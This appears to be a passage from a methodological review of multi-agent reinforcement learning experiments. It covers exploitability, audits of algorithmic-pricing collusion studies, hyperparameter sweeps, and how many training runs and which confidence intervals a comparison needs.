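$$g_i(\pi) = \max_{\pi_i'} J_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

The gain is never negative, because a player can always keep its current policy, and it is zero for every player only at a Nash equilibrium. The sum over all players, $\sum_i g_i(\pi)$, is called exploitability. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players always choose rock, each could gain 1 by switching to paper, so the sum is 2. If both choose at random with equal probabilities, the sum is 0. Many researchers halve the sum in two-player zero-sum games, so a report should state which version it uses. Reporting each player's gain is also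 useful, because one player may be easy to exploit while the other is playing its best reply.

An experimenter can measure the payoff in a pricing game over one round or over the whole future. Undercutting a high price is profitable in the next round, but whether it is profitable in the long run depends on how the rival reacts. To find out, the experimenter can freeze the rival's table, which leaves only one decision-maker. Dynamic programming, a standard method for problems whose rules are fully known, then finds the most profitable plan exactly.

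### An audit of 1,024 trained pairs

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) made this calculation for 1,024 pairs of programs. They trained each pair for two million rounds in Calvano and colleagues' market, then switched off learning and exploration to examine the frozen tables.

They began by repeating the experiment that made the original study famous, in which Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut its rival for a single round. The rival cut its own price in response, and over the next few rounds both prices returned to their earlier levels. In more than 95 percent of cases, the forced cut lowered the total profit of the program that made it. This was the original study's main evidence that the threat of punishment kept prices high.

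The audit reproduced this pattern. The rival's price fell in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and in 1,006 of them the pair went back to its old prices or its old cycle. The cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. On average it gained 0.035 at first and lost 0.208 afterwards.

The best-response gains were nevertheless large. In 1,023 of the 1,024 pairs, at least one program could have earned more by changing its strategy. Switching to the best response against a partner whose strategy was held fixed raised discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average, and by 93.7 percent in the most extreme case. Of the 2,048 programs, 124 were already playing an exact best response.

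Other tests also cast doubt on the idea of punishment. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced a program to raise its price to the monopoly level, which helps the rival, the rival still cut its price in 960 pairs. They also traced each pair's path from all 225 possible starting states. In 914 pairs, every path led to the same final prices or cycle, so these pairs would return to their usual behaviour after any disturbance. Even pairs of random, untrained tables returned to their earlier prices in 70 percent of trials, compared with 99 percent for trained pairs. A return to the old prices is therefore weak evidence of a learned punishment.

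An untrained baseline would also have helped interpret one of the audit's own results. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of permitted prices from 15 to 200 but kept training at two million rounds. Their collusion index, which is 0 at the equilibrium price and 1 at the monopoly price, fell from 0.64 to 0.23, and the differences between pairs almost disappeared. They describe this as weaker coordination, with prices still above the competitive level. But programs that had learned nothing might have charged the same price. In the original design, the starting table assumes a rival that picks its prices at random, and the best reply to such a rival is a price of about 1.58, an index of 0.23. With 200 prices the table has 8 million cells, and two million rounds can fill less than a third of them. If the audit used the same starting table, its programs may have kept their initial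 price.

### Why half the runs passed one test and almost none passed the other

One study found that 50.5 percent of runs ended in equilibrium, and the other found that one pair in 1,024 did. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two tests covered different kinds of deviation. As they read the original procedure, the Q-loss measures what a program could gain by changing one price and then going back to its own table. The audit instead allowed the program to replace its whole strategy.

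An invented example shows how a program can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose that both programs earn 10 a round. If one of them cuts its price, it earns 12 in that round, and the rival then cuts too. If the first program then follows its table, it earns 7, 8 and 9 before profits return to 10, so the cut costs it 4 overall. But suppose that it raises its price sharply during the price war instead. It earns only 6 in that round, but the rival's table happens to respond to this combination of prices with a very high price. The program undercuts that price and earns 16 before profits return to 10, which leaves it 4 ahead overall. A test of single changes finds the original cut unprofitable, because it is calculated with the program following its table after the cut. The test also doesn't cover the program's choices during the price war, because price wars are not part of the pair's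 normal behaviour.

If the test covered single changes in all 225 states, a program that passed would have no profitable plan of any length. Calvano and colleagues calculated the Q-loss over all states, and it averaged 1.8 percent. Small losses can add up. With a discount factor of 0.95, an improvement worth just under 0.9 percent of discounted profit is worth 17.5 percent in total if it is repeated every round. The 1.8 and 17.5 percent figures are therefore compatible if the Q-loss refers to single changes. The gap would be hard to explain if the Q-loss already covered complete plans.

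The original article leaves some room for doubt because it describes a comparison with the best response to the rival's strategy. But it also describes the calculation as involving linear equations, which fits the audit's reading, since a search over complete plans would not be linear. The code is public, so running both tests on the same tables could settle the question. If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right, 50.5 percent of runs met a necessary condition for equilibrium, and the share in equilibrium is lower.

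Differences in training explain part of the gap. The audit ran for a fixed number of rounds and restarted the market every 10,000, whereas the original runs continued until the strategies were stable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs under the original stopping rule, and the average gain fell to 10.4 percent. Five pairs suggest that the gain doesn't vanish, but they are too few to estimate how many runs reach equilibrium. The audit also kept the learning rate at 0.15 throughout, so nobody yet knows whether the gain from a complete plan varies across the grid as much as the equilibrium share does.

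### What survives of the original reading

Calvano and colleagues were unusually careful for their time. Earlier studies had mostly looked at prices, while they examined strategies and reported that the programs very rarely played best replies in every state. They also tested conditions under which punishment cannot work. When the programs had no memory of past prices, profits were only slightly above the competitive level. When the programs gave less weight to future profits, the profit gain fell from over 80 percent at the usual discount factor to 16 percent at 0.35. The audit did not repeat these experiments, and they remain good evidence that memory and the weight placed on future profits contribute to the high prices.

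Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, later separated genuine collusion, which rests on punishment, from spurious collusion, in which programs keep prices high because they have missed a chance to earn more. They trained programs without memory in a market with identical goods and a unit cost of 1. With random exploration, the programs almost always settled on the lowest available price above cost, about 1.07. They then removed the random exploration and set all the starting values in the tables very high, so that each price the program tried earned less than its starting value and the program moved on to another. This change in exploration was enough to keep prices well above cost, and the collusion was spurious because programs without memory cannot punish.

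They also addressed the finding, which Epivent and Lambin had reported before the audit, that programs react to price rises as they do to price cuts. This reaction does not rule out genuine collusion, because some textbook punishment strategies respond to any departure from the agreed price, including a rise. They still found it puzzling that programs should learn this by trial and error.

The audit undermines one claim in the 2020 article, that even a very smart opponent could do little to exploit the trained programs. Single price cuts are usually unprofitable, but longer plans are profitable. By the 2023 definition, the high prices are therefore partly spurious. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) supports this conclusion. In a randomised experiment, learning agents that kept the same partner learned to charge more than agents that rotated among several, and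 prices were higher even where no policy could retaliate.

### Behaviour with unfamiliar partners

If a program has learned a general strategy for keeping prices high, it should still work to some extent against a similar program from another run. Calvano and colleagues tested this by swapping partners after training, with exploration turned off but learning left on. The profit gain dropped from 85 percent to about 20 percent, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

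This result is hard to interpret because the programs kept learning, so they may have brought useful knowledge with them or learned again. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, therefore froze the programs before exchanging partners. They used 20 permitted prices and paired programs whose training had differed only in the seed. Average profits fell to roughly the competitive level and stayed there. When the new partner also had a different production cost, the measure of collusion fell by 72 percent on average. In a shorter version with the same title, Eschenbaum and Zahn add that further learning restores collusion only in the market where that learning takes place.

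Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the frozen test on their own programs with 2,000 random pairings. The collusion index fell from 0.669 with the original partner to 0.134 with a new one. The index measures prices, so 0.669 is not directly comparable to the 85 percent of Calvano and colleagues, which measures profits. If both firms steadily charged the price that corresponds to 0.669, their profit gain would be about 0.87.

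The average price for strangers is close to the equilibrium price, but few pairs priced near it. Many of their prices were at the very bottom of the permitted range, and the rest were scattered above that.

Programs can also do well with unfamiliar partners even when they can't punish a price cut. Eschenbaum and colleagues trained a second group of programs that could see their own last price but not their rival's. At some cost levels these programs learned high prices, and the prices stayed almost unchanged when the programs met unfamiliar partners. But they couldn't respond if a rival cut its price. If both firms charge 1.78 in the baseline market, either could undercut the other indefinitely and earn about 10 percent more. Such a pair would pass a test with unfamiliar partners and still have a large best-response gain.

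A program trained from another seed is only a somewhat unfamiliar opponent, since it shares the same algorithm and hyperparameters. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026), in *Artificial Collusion*, object that real competitors would have to adopt the same algorithm, start it at the same moment and choose the same hyperparameters to match these experiments. They found that the first alternative pricing rule they considered earned more than Q-learning. They also argue that Q-learning takes too long to reach collusive equilibria for a firm to benefit from them.

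### A large sweep scored by exploitability

Researchers who train programs to play games often test them against a selection of opponents. The result depends on the selection, because program A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A. Exploitability avoids this problem by measuring how a program performs against the opponent that does best against it.

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, used exploitability to compare seven algorithms in five two-player games with hidden information, including a bluffing game with dice and a version of noughts and crosses in which players cannot see each other's moves. For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 settings with three seeds each, then reran the best five with ten new seeds each, for a total of 7,000 runs. The games have millions of distinct situations for a player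 to consider, but the researchers' software could calculate exact exploitability in about 30 to 90 seconds.

In the sweep, none of the specialised methods based on game theory outperformed PPO and two similar algorithms. Many researchers had developed such methods, believing that general-purpose algorithms such as PPO could not handle these games. PSRO, one of the specialised methods, found an exact equilibrium in one game with some seeds but missed it with others at the same setting.

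PPO's bad reputation may have come from a single hyperparameter, the entropy coefficient, which sets how strongly training rewards a program for keeping its choices random. Randomness matters in games where predictable players lose. Rudolph and colleagues found that changing this coefficient alone drastically altered exploitability. Values between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the best average results, but the defaults in seven popular software libraries were between 0 and 0.01. Someone who used a default could easily have blamed the algorithm for the effects of a poorly chosen coefficient.

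Rudolph and colleagues expected the specialised methods to lose and also tuned them, which could have biased the comparison. They published every run so that others could check. The ranking applies to five games, four of them rather alike, and to training that ended after ten million steps, when the algorithms still seemed to be improving.

*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a newer algorithm, VRPO, had exploitability more than 15 percent lower than PPO and other baselines. The comparison used the same learning rates for every method but took algorithm-specific hyperparameters from the defaults of CleanRL, one of the seven libraries. If these included the entropy coefficient, tuning the baselines better might remove some of VRPO's advantage. For games too large to calculate exploitability exactly, the researchers went back to matches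 between programs. Exploitability can also be defined for language models that compete to give the answer people prefer, but it can't be calculated exactly there.

### Four checks for a trained policy

An experimenter who has a calculated equilibrium can make the following checks at every setting in a sweep.

1. Check that the policies are stable. The report should give the length of time without changes and say whether the rule covers every state or only the prices that the programs actually charge. Runs that cycle or never settle should stay in the results, because leaving them out would hide some of the effect of the hyperparameters.

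2. Measure the distance from the benchmark in each run, and say whether it is a distance in prices or in profits. The smallest distance that the permitted prices allow belongs in the report, as does the result for an untrained program. Averages alone can mislead. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), for example, found that neural-network programs learned collusive strategies faster than Q-learning, but only in a subset of runs.

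3. Freeze the other players and calculate each player's best-response gain over complete plans. Along with the typical and largest gains, it helps to give the share of runs below a tolerance chosen in advance, such as 1 percent of current profit. If an exact calculation is impossible, a newly trained opponent of the kind that Xu and colleagues used gives a lower bound on the gain.

4. Pair the frozen policies with partners from other seeds, and then with partners trained at other settings or by other algorithms. Each pairing should start from many different states, and any test with learning switched back on needs separate results. A poor result matters little if the same programs will always stay together. It matters much more if the claim is about how one program will behave in a market where its competitors can change.

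## Choosing which settings to test

A convergence rate or a best-response gain applies only to the settings in the sweep, which the experimenter chooses. Economists have found both collusive and competitive prices with the same two algorithms, PPO and deep Q-networks (DQN). DQN is a version of Q-learning that replaces the table with a neural network and learns from a replay buffer. Part of the disagreement comes from choices experimenters made before training, including the list of prices the programs could charge.

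### A ticket market with a computed equilibrium

In *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024) simulated two airlines selling seats on the same route. They used the same logit demand and unit cost as Calvano and colleagues but gave each airline 8,800 seats to sell over 20 rounds. Unsold seats were worthless after the last round, and each new episode started with full stocks.

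No formula gives the equilibrium of this market, because a firm that undercuts its rival may run out of seats. Friedrich and colleagues computed it numerically. They guessed both firms' prices for all 20 rounds, found one firm's best price schedule against the other's, then did the same for the other firm, and repeated this until neither schedule changed. The solver can stop at a schedule that beats similar ones but isn't the best overall, so they ran it from several starting points. They also proved that such a solution is still an equilibrium when the firms can react to each other during the episode. But the usual proofs that there is only one equilibrium don't apply here.

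The computed equilibrium price is 1.693 in every round, compared with about 1.47 when seats are unlimited. Undercutting is less attractive to a firm that can't serve all the customers it would win. The joint-monopoly price stays at 1.925.

Friedrich and colleagues measured the outcome with a collusion index that averages the two firms' profit gains and lowers the result when the gains are unequal. Profit gains of 0.1 each give an index of 0.1, but gains of 0 and 0.2 give 0.05. Over the last tenth of training, the index averaged 0.43 for PPO and 0.23 for DQN across 100 seeds.

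These levels are hard to interpret without an untrained baseline. Each firm chose among 15 prices between about 1.65 and 1.97. By the logit formula, two firms picking at random from this list would earn almost half of the extra profit between competition and monopoly. Their index would be somewhat lower, because their profits would often be unequal, but probably still above DQN's 0.23. The course of training is better evidence that the programs learned something, because prices first fell to the competitive level and later rose together. DQN followed the same pattern when the list included lower prices.

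### One hyperparameter at a time

For the sweep, Friedrich and colleagues changed one hyperparameter at a time and trained 40 seeds at each value. Both DQN and PPO became more competitive at low learning rates, while moderate changes at higher rates made little difference. Larger replay buffers increased collusion between DQN agents, which fits the slower undercutting that Graf and colleagues saw with large buffers. PPO became more collusive when it made more passes, or epochs, over each batch of data. The initial amount of exploration hardly mattered for either algorithm. The effect of splitting PPO's data into more, smaller batches is unclear, because Friedrich and colleagues report less collusion in the text but more in the caption of the corresponding plot.

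Friedrich and colleagues conclude that collusion is robust to the hyperparameters unless someone deliberately makes the learning targets unstable. But their example of such instability comes from an ordinary engineering choice, which is to have PPO collect data from many copies of the market at once to make better use of modern hardware. With a very large number of copies, the agents fell to competitive prices early in training and stayed there. An experimenter who used that many copies only to speed up training could therefore have reached the opposite conclusion.

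The starting point also limits what the sweep can show. Friedrich and colleagues took accepted values from existing software and refined them with grid searches over up to three hyperparameters at a time. They do not say which outcome they used to choose between settings. If they kept the settings with the highest profits, for example, they would have been selecting for collusion, and changing one value at a time would mostly have kept the sweep close to those collusive settings.

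### When the price list decides the label

In 2024, Deng and colleagues trained five algorithms in three markets, with 50 seeds for each combination. They called a run competitive if the two firms' prices were close together and their average was less than 5 percent of the way from the equilibrium price to the monopoly price. In the logit market, 38 percent of DQN runs were competitive, compared with 40 percent of PPO runs that used a list of 15 prices and 76 percent of PPO runs that could charge any price in the range. Table-based Q-learning never produced a competitive run.

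Deng and colleagues measured collusion in their other two markets from a price of zero, but the list of 15 prices changes the equilibrium. This may be why these markets seem much more collusive. With the list, PPO had no competitive runs in either market. Both have identical goods, a cost of zero and total demand of $1-p$, and in one each firm can supply only 0.6 units.

The prices on the list run from 0 to 1, and the lowest above zero is 0.071. Both firms charging 0.071 is an equilibrium, just as 21 was in the market with whole-number prices. Because of the capacity limit, both firms charging 0.143 is also an equilibrium, in which each earns 0.061. A firm that undercuts earns only 0.043, because it can sell no more than 0.6 units, and a firm that moves to the next price up earns 0.040. The table compares these equilibria with what PPO earned.

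| Market | Highest price both firms can charge in equilibrium | Profit gain at that price | PPO's average profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical goods | 0.071 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Identical goods, limited capacity | 0.143 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Logit | 1.505 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The logit row is calculated assuming the price list of Calvano and colleagues, on which 1.505 is barely an equilibrium. In the other two markets, PPO's profits match the equilibrium almost exactly, yet all its runs there count as collusive. DQN also averaged 0.48 in the market with limited capacity, with hardly any variation between runs.

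A price of zero isn't an equilibrium in that market, even if firms can charge any price instead of choosing from a list. If one firm charges zero, it sells 0.6 units and leaves some buyers unserved, so its rival can charge 0.2, sell 0.2 units and earn 0.04. The calculated benchmark was wrong. Computing each firm's best-response gain on the actual price list would have exposed this error, which a sweep over learning rates would miss.

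Table-based Q-learning still stands out after this correction, with average profit gains of about 0.88 in both markets with identical goods. The algorithms therefore do differ at the settings tested, but much of the apparent difference between markets isn't real.

### Market, algorithm or settings?

Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the comparison with 20 seeds, smaller networks and half as many rounds. In the logit market, profit gains were again close to the competitive level, at about 0.1 for DQN and 0 for PPO. This is some evidence that the earlier result did not depend on network size or training length. In the market with limited capacity, both algorithms had profit gains of about 0.3, again within the range of equilibria on a 15-price list.

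Friedrich and colleagues found substantial collusion with PPO and DQN, while both studies by Deng and colleagues found little in the logit market. The type of algorithm can't explain the difference, since the two teams used the same algorithms.

The known differences between the markets don't explain it either. Friedrich and colleagues found that DQN colluded more when they removed the limit on seats, and that both algorithms colluded more in longer episodes. The logit market of Deng and colleagues has no limit on sales and no final round, so on this evidence it should have been more collusive than Friedrich and colleagues' market, not less.

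That leaves the settings as a likely explanation. In their 2024 study, Deng and colleagues used learning rates of 0.00005 for PPO and 0.0001 for DQN, respectively five and ten times lower than those of Friedrich and colleagues. Lower rates made agents more competitive in the ticket market. The tuning procedure may have had the same effect. Deng and colleagues fixed one firm at the equilibrium price, trained the other against it, and kept the learning rate and discount factor with which the trained firm reached that price fastest. This is a sensible way to find a program that learns properly, but it selects settings that reach the competitive price quickly, and the study then measures how often programs reach that price.

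The evidence doesn't settle which of the two explanations is right. A learning rate of 0.0001 can have different effects in networks of different sizes or with differently scaled rewards, and the random baseline in the ticket market makes its index hard to compare with those of other studies. Running each team's settings in the other team's market would distinguish between the explanations, but neither team did so. Deng and colleagues' 2025 study would be hard to include in such a test because they don't give the learning rates they used for PPO and DQN.

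When Bichler and colleagues paired standard algorithms, PPO moved towards competitive prices against five of seven opponents, including a copy of itself. The exceptions were UCB and an algorithm that responds to a running estimate of its rival's price. PPO's long-term objective therefore doesn't by itself lead to high prices, but these runs used only one PPO setting, so they can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of its hyperparameters.

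### Whose settings?

Nearly all of these experiments gave both firms the same hyperparameters. Real competitors would each choose with their own profit in mind and might pick different ones. In a small test in 2025, Deng and colleagues paired table-based Q-learning programs with learning rates from 0.01 to 0.5. The faster learner usually charged less and earned more, so a firm with a slow program would have a reason to change its learning rate.

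*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) takes this reasoning to its conclusion by treating the choice of hyperparameters as a game. Two designers each choose a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor for a Q-learning program. The programs then compete for 40,000 rounds in a market with identical goods and seven possible prices, and each designer receives its program's average profit. Each hyperparameter has ten possible values, so a designer has 1,000 combinations to choose from and there are a million pairings. Carissimo and colleagues ran each pairing 40 times, which would have taken a single processor almost 13 years.

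Carissimo and colleagues found only one pair of settings from which neither designer would want to move. In that pair, both designers choose a learning rate of 0.12, an exploration rate of 0.278 and a discount factor of 0.22. The resulting prices fluctuate and are only slightly above the competitive level. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that the stable high prices in earlier studies require designers to coordinate their settings, and they regard this coordination as explicit collusion.

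The conclusion depends on which settings the designers could choose and on the outcome measure. Carissimo and colleagues describe fading exploration, which Calvano and colleagues used, as a poor choice for a designer, but their grid cannot test this because exploration stayed constant throughout each run. When they scored only the final policies and not the profits earned during learning, the designers' equilibrium moved to an exploration rate of 0.44 and a discount factor near 1. They do not report how high prices are at that equilibrium. A firm that can train its program in a simulator before using it would care about the final policy, while a firm that learns from real customers would also care about the profit lost during learning.

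A theorem in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. Its model also has two designers, but they choose only the exploration rate, and every equilibrium between them is collusive. The programs have no memory of past prices, and the designers care about long-run average profit.

The proof considers a program that never explores, facing a rival that does. Eventually the rival charges the lowest price many times in a row, which lowers the value that the first program assigns to every higher price. The first program then charges the lowest price permanently. The rival learns to charge that price too, but it keeps trying higher ones at random, and each time it loses customers to the first firm. A designer whose rival explores can therefore always earn more than the competitive profit by switching exploration off. If neither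 program explores, their starting values sometimes keep both at high prices, so average profits again exceed the competitive level. In equilibrium, then, every designer earns more than the competitive profit.

These results conflict less than their titles suggest. Conjeaud calls an outcome collusive if both firms earn anything above the competitive profit, so the slightly raised profits that Carissimo and colleagues found would qualify. The theorem also assumes that the competitive price is the lowest one available. If the programs could go lower, as they can on Calvano and colleagues' list of prices, a rival's random prices would sometimes take customers from the program that never explores, and the proof would no longer apply.

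Conjeaud's simulations cover 40 exploration rates per firm in the logit market, with 50 runs for each pair of rates. There are two equilibria. In one, neither program explores. In the other, both explore more than would be best for their joint profit, because each designer gains by setting a slightly higher rate than the rival. Competition between designers reduces collusion in these simulations but doesn't eliminate it. The two studies differ in demand, memory, outcome measure and the number of hyperparameters that designers control, so we can't tell from them which of these differences matters most.

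Den Boer and colleagues' objection to matched programs also applies to matched settings. If high prices depend on matching settings, then matching them is already a form of coordination, and the experiment's design assumes part of the result it was meant to test. This objection is strong where firms build their own software, but weaker where they buy it. Deng and colleagues point out that many sellers on Amazon and eBay use pricing tools from outside suppliers, and such sellers could end up with the same defaults without ever contacting one another.

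### From a population to a sweep

A report should therefore state the population of settings its result is meant to cover. For a pricing tool that thousands of sellers use unchanged, that population may be the supplier's default and a few close variants. If firms tune their programs independently, it has to include pairs of programs with different settings and should give more weight to settings that a profit-seeking firm would choose. One reproducible setting is enough to show that an algorithm *can* learn to collude, but showing that it usually does requires a defensible choice of the settings over which "usually" is judged. Similarly, in RLHF, a laboratory describing its own model can test a narrow range around its training recipe, but one recommending the recipe to others has to allow for the changes they are likely to make.

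The population then determines which hyperparameters to vary. Learning rates, the age of the data used for updates, the number of passes over it and the amount of exploration are obvious candidates. Choices often treated as part of the set-up also belong on the list, such as the permitted prices, the number of parallel copies and the length of training. When Bichler and colleagues paired standard algorithms that learn only from their own profits, half of the pairings needed more than about 600,000 rounds to settle at competitive prices. A study that stopped after 2,000 rounds would have found higher prices and might have attributed them to the algorithm.

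The language-model agents are an even clearer case. In the logit market, agents that saw the full price history charged roughly the monopoly price, whether they named one price or gave a probability for each. Hiding the rival's price or summarizing the history cut the collusion index by about half, and combining several such changes lowered it to 0.13. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each version had only five runs, and single runs varied widely. But an experimenter who varied only the form of the answer would have concluded that the set-up didn't matter.

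The range of values tested for a setting should include the defaults of common software and the values from earlier studies that reached a different conclusion. For PPO in a pricing market, that means testing at least the learning rates 0.00005 and 0.00025. If the outcome is still changing at the edge of the range, the range is too narrow. An experimenter can extend it until training clearly fails, and should then report where that happens.

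The spacing between values deserves as much thought as the endpoints. The effect of changing a learning rate usually depends on the proportional change, so moving from 0.01 to 0.02 can have a larger effect than moving from 0.81 to 0.82. Carissimo and colleagues used ten equally spaced learning rates from 0.01 to 1. Only one of them is below 0.1, and the neighbours of their equilibrium value of 0.12 are 0.01 and 0.23, which are almost as far apart as the ends of the range that Calvano and colleagues tested. Multiplying each value by a constant factor to get the next covers a wide range more evenly. Seven values, each about 3.2 times the last, are enough to cover the range from 0.00001 to 0.01.

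Drawing whole settings at random from the stated ranges is a practical compromise between varying one hyperparameter at a time and running a full grid. Sixty random settings have a 95 percent chance of including at least one from any given region that makes up 5 percent of the population, however many hyperparameters there are. The experimenter should fix the ranges before seeing the results. Any earlier tuning should use a criterion other than the outcome under study, and the report should name that criterion.

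## How many runs to make and how to summarise them

Every setting in a sweep needs several runs, so for a fixed total, testing more settings means fewer runs for each. Graf and colleagues made 1,690 runs, ten for each of 169 pairs of learning rates. The same total would have allowed about 100 runs for each of 17 pairs. Ten runs can distinguish a setting that nearly always works from one that nearly always fails, but they give only a rough estimate of the success rate for settings in between.

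### What a count of successes shows

Even if a setting converges in ten runs out of ten, its true convergence rate (the share of a very large number of runs that would converge) may be well below 100 percent. An exact 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of true rates compatible with that count. Its lower end is the rate $p$ at which ten successes in a row would happen only 2.5 percent of the time. Solving $p^{10} = 0.025$ gives $p \approx 0.69$, so the interval runs from 69 to 100 percent.

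| Successful runs | Exact 95 percent interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 29 to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 69 to 100% |
| 17 of 20 | 62 to 97% |
| 30 of 30 | 88 to 100% |
| 95 of 100 | 89 to 98% |
| 100 of 100 | 96 to 100% |

Two of these rows come from the price duopoly study, in which Graf and colleagues had 17 successes in 20 runs with unequal costs and 95 in 100 with three firms.

A common textbook formula puts the margin of error at $1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/R}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the observed share and $R$ is the number of runs. If all ten of ten runs show the same result, the formula gives a margin of zero, so the exact interval is safer when a rate is close to 0 or 100 percent.

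Small differences between settings are hard to establish with so few runs. If one setting converges in ten runs of ten and another in eight, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.47. Even 100 runs per setting can be too few. When Graf and colleagues gave unnormalized agents the previous offers, the convergence rate fell from about 99 to about 93 percent, and the same test gives p = 0.065. Estimating a rate near 80 percent to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 runs.

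### The best setting in a sweep

A perfect record is weaker evidence of reliability when the setting was chosen as the best of many. If all 169 pairs of learning rates had a true convergence rate of 80 percent, each would have an 11 percent chance of converging in all ten runs, and about 18 would do so. An experimenter who picked one of those 18 would report a perfect record for a setting that fails to converge in one run out of five.

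Chance would scatter those 18 pairs over the grid, whereas the reliable pairs that Graf and colleagues found lay mostly in one region. The overall pattern is therefore better evidence than any single pair. To make a claim about one chosen pair, the experimenter has to rerun it with fresh seeds and report only the new runs. In 30 fresh runs, a pair with a true success rate of 80 percent would succeed 29 or 30 times only about 1 percent of the time.

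The same problem affects average scores. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, call it maximization bias. An experimenter who reports the highest average will tend to get a higher score simply by testing more settings. For example, suppose 100 settings are equally good, and each one's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. With five runs per setting, the typical error in each average is about 4.5 points, and the highest of the 100 averages will be about 11 points too high. With 20 settings, it would be about 8 points too high.

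Patterson and colleagues regard rerunning the best-scoring setting as a reasonable start, but it discards the runs from the first stage and gives a precise score for a setting that may not be the best one. They also propose a method that takes less computation and shows how uncertain the choice is. For each setting, a program draws ten runs at random from the ten on record, allowing repeats, and averages them. It takes the highest average as one estimate of the tuned score, then repeats this many times.

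The spread of these estimates shows how much the tuned score depends on luck, but resampling doesn't remove the upward bias. The mean of the resampled maxima can never be lower than the highest of the original averages, and with 100 equally good settings it would be higher. An experimenter who can't make new runs could instead use half of the existing runs to choose the setting and the other half to score it.

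*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes an automated system in which a language model searches for better aerospace controllers. The system first trains an unchanged baseline with several seeds to measure the spread between runs. It then reruns the most promising candidates with new seeds and reports each one's new mean. A candidate passes only if this mean beats the baseline by at least two standard deviations and every rerun meets the safety constraints.

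### Runs and test questions

When the outcome is a score on a test, each run contributes many answers, and it is tempting to treat all of them as separate pieces of evidence. The answers from one run share that run's luck, however. If each run gets its own random questions, the variance of the mean over $R$ runs with $m$ questions each is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{R\,m},$$

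where $\sigma_b^2$ is the between-run variance and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between answers within a run.

Suppose an experimenter trains three runs of a model and asks each 1,000 test questions. The model gives a harmful answer 20 percent of the time on average, and this rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Variation between runs adds 0.01/3, or 0.0033, to the variance of the average rate, and variation between answers within a run adds about 0.16/3,000, or 0.00005. The standard error is the square root of the sum, or 5.8 percentage points. Pooling the 3,000 answers and ignoring the runs would give 0.7 points.

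Asking 100,000 questions per run would leave the standard error at 5.8 points. Ten runs with 100 questions each would lower it to 3.4 points, with a third as many answers in total.

With three runs, the uncertainty is larger than the standard error of 5.8 points suggests, because the spread between runs is itself an estimate. Confidence intervals usually allow for this by multiplying the standard error by 4.3 for three runs and by 2.3 for ten, compared with 1.96 for a very large number. The interval for the three runs is therefore 20 percent plus or minus 25 points, which extends below zero and gives very little information about the average rate.

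Statisticians call the pooling mistake pseudoreplication. Readers can check for it only if they know how many runs there were. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, asks authors to state the number of runs, the seeds and the hardware.

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, simulated how much ignoring variation between runs distorts an interval. At the largest between-run spread they tested, nominal 95 percent intervals that ignored this variation contained the true difference between two methods only about 53 percent of the time. Adding runs did not help, because the interval shrank along with the real error. Intervals computed by resampling both runs and test items contained the true difference 84 percent of the time with two runs and 94 to 95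 percent with five to eight.

Whether a paper reports an effect can depend on what the researchers resample to compute the interval. In *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), which studies models trained on long records of people and households, one change appeared to improve the score by 0.0037. When the researchers averaged the five seeds first and resampled only the households, the interval ran from 0.0004 to 0.0075. When they resampled the seeds as well, it ran from −0.0031 to 0.0128, and they reported no effect. They also note that five paired seeds can never reach p < 0.05 in the Wilcoxon test, a common rank-based test, because even if all five agree, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625.

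All runs usually face the same test questions, so extra runs don't average out the luck of which questions were chosen. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured this effect separately for small agents that search a grid for a red ball. The study trained two kinds of agent, one with memory and one without, using 30 seeds for each, and tested each trained agent on 64 maps. Estimating the gap between the two kinds to within 5 points takes 21 seeds for those maps and 178 for new maps. No number of seeds would give that precision for the memory-free agent's own success rate on new maps, because the uncertainty from having only 64 maps is already too large.

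### How many runs a comparison needs

To compare two training methods, the experimenter needs an estimate of the between-run standard deviation $\sigma$ and has to decide on the smallest difference $\delta$ worth detecting. For an 80 percent chance of finding a difference of that size at the usual 5 percent significance level, each method needs about

$$R \approx 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 16\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

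runs. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, each method needs about 16 runs to detect a gain of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 98 for 2 points. The spread across test questions can't take the place of $\sigma$ in this formula, because it measures a different source of variation.

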